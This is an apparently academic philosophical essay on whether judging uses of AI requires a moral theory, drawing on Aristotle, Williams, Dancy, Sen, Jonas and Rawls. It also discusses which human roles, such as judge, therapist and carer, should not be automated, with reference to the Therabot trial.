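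Ganz is more convincing about communities than about AI. The people of a town can see that a row of AI-generated murals is ugly without first producing a theory of beauty. This gives them a reason not to commission any more, but hardly a reason to stop someone from hanging one at home. It is less clear that AI consists of fixed procedures. A language model acquires its abilities from an enormous number of examples rather than from steps written down by programmers, which is more like developing an eye for something than following a manual. Aristotle offers Ganz a better argument by distinguishing practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. He thinks that nobody can be practically wise without being good, so an AI system that gave excellent advice might be very clever and still not wise.

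A defender of the good-first view can quote Aristotle too, since he says that the practically wise person deliberates about the good life as a whole and should know both general truths and particulars. But he adds that if people can have only one kind of knowledge, they should prefer knowledge of particulars, and he thinks that they reach general truths from particular ones. He also says that only a good person can see the right end, because wickedness distorts how people see it. So people need some grasp of the good to judge well, but they get it mainly from upbringing and experience, and a written account comes later.

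Experience can also train people to judge badly. Experienced Athenians saw nothing wrong with owning slaves, and neither did Aristotle. This is a serious objection to trusting anybody's trained moral judgement, but it gives only limited support to theory, because Aristotle defended slavery with a theory. He argued in the *Politics* that some people lack the capacity to deliberate and are better off with a master. Anyone who had watched slaves run a household or plan an escape had good evidence against this.

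### Thick concepts and the demand for one theory

Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, asks why anyone should expect a single theory behind all our moral concerns. People care about promises, consequences, loyalty, courage and much else, concerns inherited from many different religious and social traditions. Some philosophers try to explain all of them in terms of duty, and others in terms of good outcomes, but Williams sees no reason to think that the truth about ethics, if there is one, is simple enough to state with one or two concepts. People often choose reasonably between jobs, holidays and companions without converting the considerations into a common unit, though philosophers may believe that weighing them rationally requires one.

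Tasioulas uses bail decisions to show what the search for one measure can leave out. Some advocates of algorithms in the courts treat a bail decision as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Judges usually also consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants. A program might predict absconding better than any judge and still decide bail badly, because the decision depends on more than prediction.

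Williams thinks that much of our moral knowledge lies in what he calls thick concepts, such as *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*. Philosophers contrast these with thin concepts, such as *right* and *ought*. The facts determine whether a thick concept applies, so people can use it correctly or incorrectly, and when it does apply they usually have a reason to act. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that one could separate "brutal" into a neutral description and a recommendation. Williams doubts that a neutral description can always pick out the same acts. An observer who did not understand why people mind brutality could not predict which new acts they would call brutal.

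Suppose a care home installs a machine that undresses and washes its residents, and a visitor calls it degrading. Nobody needs a theory of dignity to give this reason against the machine, or to check and revise it. Other people can find out whether anybody asked the residents, whether the door is shut and whether a resident can stop the machine. If several residents say they find it much less humiliating than having a stranger wash them, the visitor might withdraw the word, or apply it only to residents who had no choice.

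The visitor's friend could still ask why degradation matters, and Hooker thinks that such questions eventually lead to moral theory. Williams thinks that the reasons must end in at least one that has no further support, and if one such reason is acceptable, it is hard to see why several are not. He also thinks that people don't justify beliefs through a single chain of reasons, in science or in ethics. Like Woodward, he uses Neurath's image of the ship, but he uses it to show that the sailors can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. The visitor has given a reason when she says that the machine degrades people. Someone who doubts that reason has to rely on another belief, and may not find one that is more secure.

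Judging without a theory could be an excuse for prejudice. *Unchaste* and *blasphemous* are thick concepts too, and people have used them with complete confidence to ruin lives. The same suspicion applies to Leon Kass's claim that repugnance at human cloning can express a wisdom people cannot put into words. Williams replies that "prejudice" has several meanings. If it means any belief without a foundation, everyone is prejudiced, including scientists. If it means a belief that someone has not thought about, the cure is to think about it, which doesn't require constructing a theory. People with racist or sexist prejudices usually avoid examining them because the beliefs suit them.

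Williams imagines an employer who hires men because they are intelligent and reliable, but turns down equally intelligent and reliable women. He could remove the inconsistency by saying openly that he wants someone intelligent, reliable and male, but he would be just as unjust. A better way to criticise him is to ask what he is trying to do, which is to find somebody who can do the job, and whether he believes his stated reasons only because they are convenient. People can examine objections to AI in the same way. Suppose a therapist says that nobody should use an AI psychotherapist because it cannot keep secrets. When an audit shows that it keeps them better than her clinic does, she immediately switches to another reason, and then to a third. Her colleagues may fairly suspect that she is protecting her income. She could still be right, since people sometimes have a good reason that they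 can't put into words, but she has given others grounds to trust her less.

Williams himself limits what thick concepts can establish. He imagines a society whose members share the same thick concepts and never question them. They can know that an act falls under one of their concepts, but not that the concepts are good ones to have, because they have never asked. If they do ask, they may stop using a concept and lose the knowledge they expressed with it, which is why Williams says that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge". Modern societies reflect a great deal, and an argument about whether AI companions are *unnatural* soon becomes an argument about whether anyone should use that word as a criticism. *Degrading* has survived such questioning much better than *unnatural*, so the visitor to the care home has a stronger claim to knowledge than someone who simply finds the machine unnatural.

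### Reasons that change sides

Dancy is the leading defender of *moral particularism*, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles. His argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to a woman, she normally has a reason to believe it is red. But if she knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance gives her a reason to believe it is blue. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but may count in favour of doing it for someone who wants to protest against the law.

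Dancy calls this the holism of reasons, and thinks that moral reasons would be very odd if they worked differently. It is usually good to be considerate, but wiping a torturer's brow is no better for being considerate. If a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, a principle under which it always counts the same way will sometimes mislead. Dancy allows that a few features may always count the same way, but he claims that people can judge well without knowing which ones do.

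Volunteers on a suicide helpline could practise with an AI voice that nobody can tell from a human one, and its realism would be the best thing about it. But if the helpline used the same voice to answer a caller who thinks he has reached a person, that realism would allow the helpline to deceive him. A *generalist*, who thinks that moral judgement depends on principles, will say the example only shows that realism is the wrong feature to judge by, because deception always counts against a use of technology and the volunteers are not deceived.

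Dancy usually responds by looking for an exception to the new principle. For instance, the police might use the same voice to deceive a kidnapper. The generalist can add a clause about kidnappers, and more clauses as other exceptions turn up. Dancy thinks the finished formula would no longer state a reason, only guarantee that it contained one. That seems right about the helpline. The call is wrong because the man thinks he is talking to a person, and his not being a kidnapper is no part of the reason.

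The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out a better generalist reply, which is that reasons may vary in a regular way. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when it is consistent with the moral law, so a reason can vary even though the principle behind it stays the same. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge also argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a limited number of features mattered in regular ways. But even if they are right that principles exist, it does not follow that a person has to know them before judging, just as children can hear that a sentence is wrong long before they can state a rule of grammar.

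Dancy's account suggests how judgement without theory could guide us on new technologies. He holds that past cases teach people what to look out for. If something mattered in one case, that is a reason to check whether it matters in the next, though it may not. This is close to casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from settled cases to new ones. Someone wondering about a program that imitates the dead could think about mediums, who took money from the bereaved and lied to them, and about letters and recordings, which many people treasure. They could then ask whether the program deceives its users, who profits from it, and whether the users can stop. Williams agrees that people must have learned something to respond to new cases, but sees no reason why it must be a rule they could state. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, also call it a fallacy to think that AI leaves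 us with an ethical blank slate, although they recommend Aristotle's ethics as the best framework for thinking about AI.

Comparisons with older practices help least when what matters about a technology is new. No spirit medium has ever talked to ten million mourners at once, so the history of mediums can't show how an AI that did so would affect a country's funerals. A moral theory might help people notice such an effect. But theorists also learned from older cases, so a theory that applies to the new case may still give the wrong judgement about it.

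Another worry is that particularism makes special pleading easy. Every case differs from every other, so a company can accept that employers should not film workers in changing rooms and still claim that some difference makes its own changing room an exception. Dancy thinks this worry is genuine. Principles offer less protection than they seem to, because the company can write an exception into its principle and then apply it consistently. But a published rule at least gives workers something to cite, and an inspector can enforce it without winning an argument about each camera. Particularism is much more plausible as an account of how a wise person judges than as advice to someone drafting a law.

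### Comparing two options without an ideal

Many decisions about technology are choices between two imperfect options. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen argues that people can make such choices without first describing a perfectly just society. As Valentini, a critic of Sen, summarises the argument, knowing what such a society would look like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two real ones. Sen illustrates both points with analogies, which openDemocracy recounts. Thinking that the *Mona Lisa* is the most perfect picture in the world doesn't settle the choice between a Picasso and a Van Gogh, so knowing the ideal isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because people can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is higher than both.

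Suppose a city council is choosing between two programs that decide who gets emergency housing. They cost the same and are equally accurate, but only one gives each applicant an explanation and a right to appeal to an official. The council can see that this one is better without knowing how a perfectly just city would house people.

La Vie des idées objects that height is a simple and well-known measure, whereas people who argue about justice also argue about what to measure. This doesn't matter in the housing example, where one program is better in one respect and no worse in any other, but it matters a great deal when each option has an advantage. Sen's own example is of three children quarrelling over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Each has a good claim, and Sen doubts that reasonable people will ever agree on how to rank them.

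Judgements can therefore conflict, and Sen accepts that some of these conflicts will remain. A theory would not necessarily resolve them, because theories can conflict too. A utilitarian might give the flute to the child who can play it, an egalitarian to the poorest child and a libertarian to the child who made it. Sen thinks a partial ranking is often enough. People may disagree about whether an AI psychotherapist is better than a human one with a long waiting list, but still agree that an honest AI psychotherapist is better than one that pretends to be human, and they can act on that.

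Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues for ideal theory. People also have to decide how to weigh different principles, and what to do when making society more just in the long run requires one generation to make sacrifices for later ones. Technology often raises this difficulty. A town with no therapists may be right each year to prefer an AI psychotherapist to nothing, yet find after twenty years that nobody nearby trains as a therapist any more. Each choice was better than the alternative, but the town might not have chosen the result. Sen could reply that the town should compare the two long-term futures instead of each year's choices, and that this would still be a comparison of two options. But the town would then have to decide how much today's patients should give up for people who are not yet ill, and it can't work that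 out just by comparing the two futures.

Sen's argument is also narrower than the judgement-first view. He objects to the search for a perfect society, but a utilitarian can use their theory to compare two housing programs, by adding up the effects of each, without having to describe one. It doesn't refute Woodward either, whose list of basic goods is meant as a standard for comparing options, not as a description of a perfect society. It does refute the claim that a society must agree on its ultimate goal before it can call any technology a step in the wrong direction.

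### What people are afraid to lose

Hans Jonas thought that people often discover what they value only when something threatens it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argues that older moral rules mostly concerned people living near one another at the same time, but modern technology can affect the whole future of humanity and alter what human beings are like. We therefore need to know what is worth protecting, but Jonas thinks we are bad at saying what it is because we take it for granted while we have it. People recognise an evil more easily than a good and disagree about it less. Someone who has never thought much about health, for example, learns its value by becoming ill. Jonas concludes that we should imagine the losses a technology might bring and consult our fears before our wishes, a method he calls the heuristics of fear. He adds that when the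 stakes are as high as the survival or integrity of humanity, people should give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one.

One of Jonas's examples is giving schoolchildren drugs to make them willing to learn. Parents might find it hard to define what education is for, but if they picture a classroom of attentive, medicated children, many will realise they wanted their children to take an interest in things for themselves. The same method works for milder technologies. Someone who imagines a program writing every letter of condolence may notice for the first time that the clumsiness of such letters was part of their value, because it showed that somebody had tried.

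Jonas says that fear can help us find the good but cannot prove that we have a duty to preserve it, and he devotes much of the book to a metaphysical foundation for that duty. He argues that living things have purposes of their own, that the existence of purposes is itself good, and that this gives human beings a duty to make sure that humanity continues. His clearest illustration is a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he says, places a demand on the people around it. Jonas therefore agrees with the judgement-first philosophers about how people find out what matters, but is much closer to Woodward about how they justify it. A reader can accept his method and reject his metaphysics, since the parents' discovery about education doesn't depend on a theory of purpose in nature, but that reader can no longer use Jonas's answer to why the loss would matter.

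Fear is also a poor guide to what people lose by refusing a technology. People can picture a patient confiding in a machine much more easily than the thousands on a waiting list who never see anybody. A method that starts from what people fear losing will tend to favour what they already have.

### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a test for this tendency in their 2006 paper *The Reversal Test*. They were writing about proposals to raise human intelligence, which many people expect to turn out badly. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether reducing it would also be bad. If the person says yes, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best possible. This might be true, but it would be quite a coincidence, so the person should explain it. If they can't, we have grounds to suspect *status quo bias*, a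 preference for the present state of things just because it is the present one.

Suppose pupils at a school spend an hour a day with an AI tutor. The head proposes two hours, and a father objects that the children would be worse off. He says they would also be worse off with half an hour. Yet the school chose one hour only because it could not afford more. The father needs to explain why the best amount for the children happens to be the amount the school could afford.

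Someone who wants to keep the children's time with the tutor at one hour may be able to explain why both more and less would be worse. Perhaps the first hour goes on exercises that the teacher has no time to mark, and a second would replace the class discussion in which the children learn to disagree with each other. These reasons are about the children, so they would apply whatever amount the school had started with. If the children already spent two hours with the tutor, he would have reason to ask for one. But if he can say only that the children are used to an hour, he would also have defended two hours at a school that began with two. In that case he is attached to the present amount and has given no reason for preferring it. He might instead say that half an hour would be better still, and he would then pass the test easily because he doesn't favour the present amount.

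Bostrom and Ord accept that change can itself cause problems. Teachers would have to rewrite their lessons, and the school might struggle to go back. These are good reasons to move slowly or run a trial, and they fit Woodward's point that societies seldom get a second attempt. But they weaken as the change becomes easier to undo.

The test concerns only overall consequences, so it does not address a father who objects that the school promised human teaching and is breaking its word. It also needs a quantity that can go both up and down, and a state with no AI psychotherapists cannot have fewer. One can get round this by choosing another quantity, such as how much help with distress people get without another human being, since they already get some from self-help books and online courses. If the objector to the AI psychotherapist would be sorry to lose the books, she needs to explain why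 she accepts them but not a program, because otherwise she may simply be used to books.

### Judgements and principles that correct each other

She can work this out using Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*. In *A Theory of Justice*, he proposes that people start from their considered judgements and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, people can revise either one, depending on which they have more reason to keep. They keep revising until the principles and judgements fit together, and begin again if another case creates a new conflict.

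The objector might start with the judgement that no one in despair should have a machine for a therapist, and explain it with the principle that people in distress should get help only from someone who cares about them. That principle rules out self-help books, which seems absurd. It also rules out a brilliant surgeon who feels nothing for his patients, whom most people would prefer to a kind surgeon with shaky hands. So she revises the principle. Caring matters when part of what a person needs is for someone to understand and mind what has happened to them. The new principle allows the book and the surgeon, but it also allows a program that takes a patient through exercises for a fear of spiders. She had meant to object to that program too, so she now has to give up either the principle or part of her original judgement, and she may well decide that the spider program is fine.

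She judged first and then revised her judgement. She ended with a narrower objection and a better reason for it. She didn't need a complete moral theory to do this, since the principle covers only one kind of help and she can't yet say what should happen when it conflicts with the relief of suffering.

One complaint is that someone with consistent prejudices could reach equilibrium without losing any of them. A slave-owner, for example, might adjust his principles until they fitted his judgements. Norman Daniels answered this in 1979 by distinguishing narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, people fit principles only to their own judgements, while in the wide kind they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about things like what persons are and how societies work. The slave-owner would then have to defend his beliefs about the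 people he owned against the evidence, and the objector would have to find out whether patients who know they are talking to a program still feel understood. Wide equilibrium does not guarantee that people will lose their prejudices, because their background theories may also be wrong, but it subjects those prejudices to many more tests.

Williams thinks the method suits some people but not others. It makes sense for those who have to live together in one society, want agreement more than they want to express their own outlooks, and want to settle disputes by principles that everyone can state in public. It doesn't matter that the judgements they begin with are merely their own, because they are looking for an ethics for themselves. But it is hard to say who belongs to the group, and as it gets larger and more varied, its members share fewer judgements to start from. This is a problem for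 AI, since a company may sell the same companion program in Texas, Kerala and Japan. Williams also sees no reason why the principles must come with a procedure for settling every conflict between them, since people can leave some conflicts to judgement.

Reflective equilibrium still requires less theory in advance than Woodward does. Rawls doubted that anyone ever quite reaches it, so a society that waited for it before refusing a technology would probably never refuse one. People have to act on their current judgements and principles, knowing they may need to revise them.

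### Which kinds of need remain

A person may need a theory to know that a use of technology is wrong, to justify saying so, to settle the matter with others by law, or to deal with new cases. The five arguments are strongest in showing that people can know without one. Aristotle shows how someone can recognise what a case requires without being able to prove it, Williams shows that people can apply a word like *degrading* correctly without a theory behind it, and Dancy shows that they need no list of principles. Sen adds that they can know one option is worse than another without knowing which is best. None of this shows that a particular judgement about AI is knowledge. For that, the nurse has to have seen the program at work, and the visitor to the care home has to listen to the residents. Jonas gives people a way to notice what they value but leaves open whether they are right to value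 it.

Williams gives the main argument that a moral judgement can be justified without a theory. If every chain of reasons ends somewhere, a person who stops at "it degrades them" has still given a reason. Dancy supports this by denying that a reason needs a principle to guarantee it. Aristotle, Sen and Jonas offer less support. On Aristotle's account of experience, a nurse may know more than she can justify to her managers. Sen's comparisons need an agreed measure whenever each option has an advantage, and Jonas thought that justification did require a theory of the good.

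These arguments are least useful for law. Sen's argument helps most, because a council can vote for the better of two housing programs while its members disagree about justice. But a particularist has little to offer an inspector who needs a rule, and trained perception is hard to write into a statute. Laws need rules that officials can apply, but whether the people who vote for those rules need to share a theory is a separate question.

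People without a moral theory still have something to go on when they judge a new case. Aristotle, Williams and Dancy explain how experience can carry over to something unfamiliar. Jonas designed his method for technologies that nobody has yet lived with, and people can use Sen's to rank two new devices once they know what matters about them. But they may not notice what is new about a program that talks to ten million people at once, and a principle may help them see something that experience has not prepared them for.

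## Arguments about which human roles should not be automated

A human role is a position, such as judge, nurse or teacher, that people fill in relation to others and that has its own purposes and duties. When a clinic replaces its therapists with a program, the patients may lose something, the therapists lose their work, and after some years the town may have nobody left who knows how to provide therapy. People who object to automating a role usually have one of these losses in mind, though they don't always say which. The distinction matters because a patient who is happy with the program can dismiss an objection made on her behalf, but not one made on behalf of her therapist or of people who will fall ill in thirty years.

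### What Therabot leaves open

The objections are easier to examine if the program works, and the Therabot trial is the best-known evidence that such a program could. Researchers at Dartmouth randomly assigned people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot or to a control group of 104 people without access to it. For the first four weeks, Therabot prompted users to type out how they felt. For the next four, they could start conversations themselves but got no prompts. They used it for an average of six hours in total. Symptoms of depression fell the most, while anxiety symptoms fell by 31% and worries about weight and body image by 19%.

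Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes the control group in Dartmouth's Therabot trial as a waitlist, so the trial showed that Therabot was better than waiting. When Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, likens its results to those of good outpatient therapy, he is comparing them with results from other people's studies. A review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, calls for larger trials that compare such programs with another active treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made a stricter comparison than the Dartmouth trial by assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. They found no significant difference in depression or anxiety.

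Jacobson's team also stood ready to step in if a user became suicidal or the program answered badly. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that such programs can endanger people in a crisis if clinicians don't oversee them. The performance objection to an unsupervised AI psychotherapist therefore still applies. But the programs are improving fast, so the case against one should not rest entirely on this objection. Suppose that a later program overcomes it.

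Therabot's users reported about as much trust and collaboration with the program as patients report with human therapists. They often wrote to it in the middle of the night and treated it almost like a friend, which Jacobson hadn't expected. This is evidence against the prediction that patients could not feel a bond with a machine, but it doesn't address the objection that such a bond isn't worth much because there is nobody at the other end.

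### What the person served may lose

Courts are a good test of this kind of objection because the case for automating them is strong. Ober and Tasioulas cite an estimate that only 46% of the world's people live under the protection of the rule of law, and report backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. An AI judge would be quick and cheap, work at all hours, and treat like cases alike. Supporters admit that no system is good enough yet, but they think no objection of principle would remain once a panel of legal experts could not tell an AI judge's decisions from those of a good human judge.

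Tasioulas answers, in both this paper and his earlier one, that people rightly care about how a court reaches a decision as well as the result. Ober and Tasioulas build on this to propose a human right to a human decision. It would cover decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, duties or basic interests, such as whether to hire someone, lend them money, send them to prison or put them ahead of others for medical treatment. Under their proposal, AI systems should not make some of these decisions at all. Where AI may decide, the person affected could opt out in advance or appeal to a human afterwards.

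Ober and Tasioulas give three reasons for keeping human judges that don't depend on whether the machine gets the right answer. First, litigants want an explanation that gives the actual reason for the decision. A system called Lex Machina predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers do, but it relies partly on the sum at stake and the names of the judge and the parties. A company that lost its patent on that basis would have no reason to accept the ruling, even if a court would have ruled the same way. Second, litigants want a judge who can answer for the decision. The officials who bought the system are answerable for buying it, but they never considered the particular case. The third reason is solidarity. A judge who shows mercy to a man with an abusive childhood can think that in his place she might have done the same. A machine can't, because it never had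 a childhood.

Of these, only solidarity is clearly an objection in principle. If engineers built a system whose stated reasons actually caused its decisions, it would meet the demand for explanation by Ober and Tasioulas's own standard. They say that no current or foreseeable system can choose to apply the law and so be accountable for applying it, which leaves open the possibility that a later one could. They recognize this, and say that solidarity would still be missing if the judge were a conscious and autonomous machine.

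Justifying the demands for explanation and accountability takes very little theory of the good. A right-first philosopher can say that anyone the state locks up deserves a reason and somebody to hold responsible, without saying what makes a human life go well. Justifying the demand for solidarity takes more. Suppose two prisoners each have a year taken off their sentences, one by a judge who pities him and the other by a program that weighs his childhood correctly. Ober and Tasioulas think that the same sentence means something different in the two cases, and many people will agree without needing a theory. But suppose the first prisoner also waited three years in jail for the judge, while the second had his hearing within a week. Anyone who still prefers the first prisoner's treatment must think that mercy from a fellow human being is worth a great deal, and has to explain why.

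Letting people opt out avoids much of this difficulty, because each defendant can decide how long they are willing to wait for a human judge. But a government could let the queue for human judges grow until defendants had almost no choice. The reciprocity between citizens that Tasioulas finds in a human court also seems to belong to everyone who lives under the court's rulings, so one defendant may not be able to give it up. Human courts don't reliably supply solidarity either. A magistrate from a comfortable family who is hearing her thirtieth shoplifting case of the morning may feel none, although she is capable of it.

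The right to a human decision would not rule out an AI psychotherapist, because a therapist seldom decides anything about a patient's rights. It would apply to the clinic's decision about who sees a human therapist and who gets the program, which may be the decision patients most want to contest.

The argument from solidarity applies to therapists as well as judges, since a widow might well want to talk to somebody who can also lose a husband. But Jacobson suspects that people were at ease with Therabot because it would not judge them, and a man who is deeply ashamed of something he has done may prefer a program because it is not a fellow human being. This fits Dancy's view that the same feature can count in favor of something in one case and against it in another. The shared human condition that makes a merciful judge valuable may make a therapist harder to talk to. The patient is also deciding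 about his own life. As far as the patient's interests go, the argument therefore supports telling patients what they are talking to and keeping human therapists available, but it gives much weaker support to forbidding the program to adults who choose it.

### What the person in the role may lose

People most often describe what a therapist or teacher would lose to automation, apart from an income, by using the distinction between internal and external goods in MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who is bribed with sweets to play chess and gets more if he wins. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat. If he comes to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess calls for, cheating will defeat his own purpose. The sweets are an *external good*, because he could have got them in some other way. The analysis, imagination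 and competition are *internal goods*, which a person can have only by taking part in the activity or one very like it.

MacIntyre calls an activity a *practice* if it is cooperative, complex and established, and if people gain internal goods by trying to meet its standards of excellence. He counts architecture as a practice, but not bricklaying. He also thinks that people without experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods. This supports the judgement-first view, because a good nurse can know what her work offers before anyone has a theory of the good life that includes nursing.

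In a 2011 article, the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor applied the idea to robots that care for the old and sick. Most of the discussion had concerned the patients, but she asked how the robots would affect the carers. By feeding, washing and sitting with someone who depends on them, people learn patience and empathy, and see that they will one day need such care themselves. A daughter who leaves this work to a machine may be spared much hardship, but she may also never find out that she was capable of doing it.

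Woodward gives a list of activities that people could automate out of existence and shouldn't, on the ground that people have certain goods by doing these things and not merely as a result of them:

- making, performing and appreciating art;
- caring for others, which includes parenting, elder care, health care, social work, most education and psychotherapy;
- practical deliberation, which is why there should be no robot judges, lawmakers or ethical consultants.

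The argument for the last item is the weakest. Woodward observes that people can do almost anything mental without attention once they are used to it, but always deliberate consciously about what to do in a new situation. He infers that deliberation is a special source of human dignity. But seasickness is also always conscious, and it is not a source of dignity. Even if he is right about deliberation, the judge is the one who deliberates, and a defendant might reasonably ask why she should give up a fairer trial for the sake of the judge's flourishing.

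Care is a more promising case, because Woodward thinks that love benefits the person who gives it as well as the person who receives it. He objects to a robot that paints only if it causes people to stop painting. By the same reasoning, one AI psychotherapist in a town with plenty of human ones does no harm to the good he wants to protect, but there is harm when hardly anybody is left who listens to other people's troubles. His objection therefore rests partly on a prediction that people will stop doing what machines can do, and chess suggests that this prediction can be wrong. Computers have been able to beat every human player for decades, and people still play because nobody ever needed the moves for anything else. Patients need to get better, however, and if a program helps them do this more cheaply, most of them may leave their human therapists, so human therapy is in much greater danger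 than human chess.

*Offloading Ourselves* suggests that the deepest problem with automating teaching and preaching may be the effect on the teacher rather than on the audience. Boyd describes a churchgoer who notices that a learned and well-constructed sermon fell flat, and then hears from the pastor that the week was busy and AI wrote it. He also asks how a student would feel after thanking a teacher for a wise lecture and learning that ChatGPT had produced it. Someone who works out each week what to say to a particular group of people becomes more thoughtful by doing it, and someone who stops may become less so, even if the AI's sermons are excellent.

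The role of student can also have internal goods. Boyd reports that the philosopher Jennifer Frey found that students in her honours college at the University of Tulsa almost never used AI to cheat once they saw that "their own humanity is at stake". They were presumably keen students to begin with, but they valued learning for itself, as the child in MacIntyre's example comes to value the game after he stops caring about the sweets.

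Automation can also deprive people of achievement. To achieve something, a person usually has to bring about a result through their own skill and against some difficulty, so a therapist who merely signs off the program's work has not achieved the patient's recovery. The environmental writer Bill McKibben makes a similar point about sport in *Enough* (2003), which opposes the genetic engineering of human beings. He had trained for a marathon and run it slowly, and thought the race mattered because it tested what he could do. Engineered runners would be faster, but nobody could say how much of the result was theirs. Tasioulas treats achievement as part of well-being. He argues that a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would not be giving people good lives, because living well consists in successfully *doing* worthwhile things. For most adults, work is one of the main places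 to do them.

All these writers face the problem that the benefits of a role to the person who fills it, though they count for something, seem to count for little against serious suffering in the people the role exists to help. Firefighters need courage and loyalty, and many of them say that nothing else compares with the job, but nobody would keep buildings flammable so that they could go on doing it. If a pill cured depression, it would be monstrous to withhold it so that therapists could keep using their skill.

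A defender of internal goods can answer that most cases are less stark. Patients might do equally well either way, with the human clinic merely costing more. Someone must then decide how much the therapists' work is worth to them and whether others should pay for it. That decision requires a theory of the good, as MacIntyre recognised. Practices make conflicting demands, and he argues that people can choose between them only arbitrarily without some idea of what a whole life is for. A therapist can know from experience that her work is worth doing, but she can't learn from that experience that it is worth a higher tax on her neighbours.

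### What a society may forget how to do

Most arguments about AI in courts and hospitals concern machines that make mistakes. In *The Death of Judgment?*, Thomas Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, considers the case where the machine's advice is reliably better than the official's own judgement. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) sets out the paper's argument.

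If a judge knows that a system is right more often than she is, it is usually rational for her to follow it, as she would a more experienced colleague. But she will face thousands of cases, and she loses a little practice each time she defers. Her court may add to the pressure to defer by requiring written reasons only from judges who depart from the recommendation. After twenty years she may no longer be able to tell when the system is wrong, and then she no longer controls it in any useful sense. Kant thought that people remain dependent on others' guidance because they lack the courage to think for themselves. Smith says that this judge is different because each of her decisions to defer was sound, and that telling her to be braver won't help.

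Ober and Tasioulas similarly expect that young lawyers who never decide real cases would not develop judicial virtues, and that the public would have fewer people able to check the systems or the companies that make them. Boyd extends the worry to science, where AI may find new medicines while people lose the habits of inquiry and it becomes less clear who is responsible for how the results are used. He also cites the American military's Maven system, which helps select targets. News reports suggest that its operators have too little time to check its information, so the person who formally decides does little more than press a button.

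If human capacities matter because people will need them when a system fails or someone tampers with it, then anyone who wants hospitals and courts to work has a reason to preserve them, whatever their theory of the good. Airlines, for example, can make pilots practise landing by hand without taking a view on the place of flying in a good life. But this reason gets weaker as the machines get better. If neither the machines nor their backups ever failed, someone who still wanted judges to exercise judgement would need a different reason. They could say, as Woodward does, that deliberating well is part of human flourishing.

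Smith's alternative avoids this. He says that when people decide about their own affairs, they may weigh the value of taking part for themselves. When an official decides about somebody else, human judgement is needed because the person affected has a claim to a decision by an office that is accountable for it. That claim belongs to the litigant, not to the judge. So the judge may use the machine's analysis, but she has to make it her own and be able to defend it, instead of merely signing it. This right-first argument also answers the complaint that defendants should not have to suffer for the sake of the judge's self-development, because the rule does not exist to protect her development.

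The judge may be unable to meet this requirement, though. By hypothesis, the system's analysis is better than hers, and it may rest on comparisons with more cases than she could read. She can adopt the system's reasons if she can follow them, but otherwise she must either sign without understanding or substitute a decision that is probably worse. Smith also warns that software often prepares the file and may determine which questions reach her at all. Counting correct rulings would not reveal this. He concludes that courts will have to design their procedures to preserve judgement, and that the benefit of doing so will become harder to measure as the machines improve. That will make the procedures hard to justify to a finance ministry.

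Smith's distinction leads to the opposite conclusion for most psychotherapy. Patients mostly decide about their own affairs, so they may judge for themselves what a human therapist is worth. But when a therapist acts as an official, for example by recommending that a hospital detain a suicidal patient, that patient has the same claim as the litigant. The distinction doesn't cover a long decline in ordinary skill. If nearly everyone in a town takes their troubles to a program, friends and parents may lose the ability to listen well, though no single patient's choice caused the loss. Someone could care about this for practical reasons, since programs can be withdrawn or become more expensive. But most people who care would do so even without those reasons, because they think being able to comfort one another is part of living well together. They are relying on an idea of the good, though one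 that many moral theories share.

### The case for handing the work over

The case for automation needs the least theory when the work injures people. Miners breathe dust, and content moderators watch videos of torture so that others don't have to. Nobody needs a theory of human flourishing to see that it would be better if machines did this work, provided that the workers had another source of income. The judgement-first view therefore doesn't inherently favour refusing automation, since people can know that a machine should take over a task just as directly as they can know that it shouldn't.

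Much the same applies to people who currently get no help. Jacobson told Dartmouth that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Refusing AI psychotherapy would leave many of them without help, and the objector owes them a better reason than that the program has never been bereaved. This argument assumes only that relieving misery is good, which the objector already believes.

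Dull work is a harder case. Woodward describes a disagreement between people who welcome automation as an escape from drudgery and critics such as the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, who thinks industrial efficiency destroys the interdependence that holds communities together. Woodward replies that neither freedom from work nor interdependence is good in itself. Freedom is good if people use it for art, learning or contemplation, and interdependence is good if it leads to friendship and a shared way of life. Natural law can therefore support automating dull work. On Woodward's view, a parcel sorter who could spend her days learning the cello would be better off, as long as she kept her friends.

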